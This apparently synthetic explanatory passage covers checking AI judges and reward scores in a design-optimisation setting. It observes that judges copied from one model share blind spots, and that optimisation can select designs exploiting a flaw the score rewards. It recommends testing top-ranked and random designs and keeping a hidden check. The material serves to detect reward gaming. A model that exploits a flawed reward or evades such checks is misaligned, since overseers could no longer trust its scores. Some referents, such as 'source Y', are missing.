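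Adding judges doesn't always add independence. All the agents on the *Debate as Reward* panel were copies of the same model. Splitting the work among them removed the false approvals that a single judge made on the 177 examples, but the copies may still all miss other faults. Before paying for a second judge, the engineer should test both on designs with known faults and count how many they both miss.

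### Building random designs as well as the best ones

None of these studies tested regularly carrying out ideas as a safeguard during training, so the case for doing it is indirect. Ratings of AI research ideas fell after researchers carried out the ideas, which shows that scores given beforehand can be badly wrong. To learn when her score stops predicting results, the engineer can build some of the top-ranked designs and some random ones every few months.

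Testing the top-ranked designs shows whether the score is rewarding a flaw. In the humidity example, a random sample of 20 designs would include no flawed designs 82% of the time. But among 20 designs that each scored highest in a separate batch of 100, about half would have the flaw, and a test in humid air would expose it almost immediately.

Comparing the top-ranked designs with the random ones shows whether the score helps select designs that work. If both groups work equally often, the ranking adds nothing. But small samples can reveal only large differences. If 12 of 20 top-ranked designs work and 5 of 20 random ones do, the gap is 35 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 29 percentage points.

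She can use some of the results to correct the judge, but should keep the rest out of training as a hidden check. Random designs also haven't gone through the selection that normally removes dangerous ones. With source Y, about one in 21 would fall below the safety limit, so she should test the designs on bottles of water and leave out any that would be dangerous even to build.
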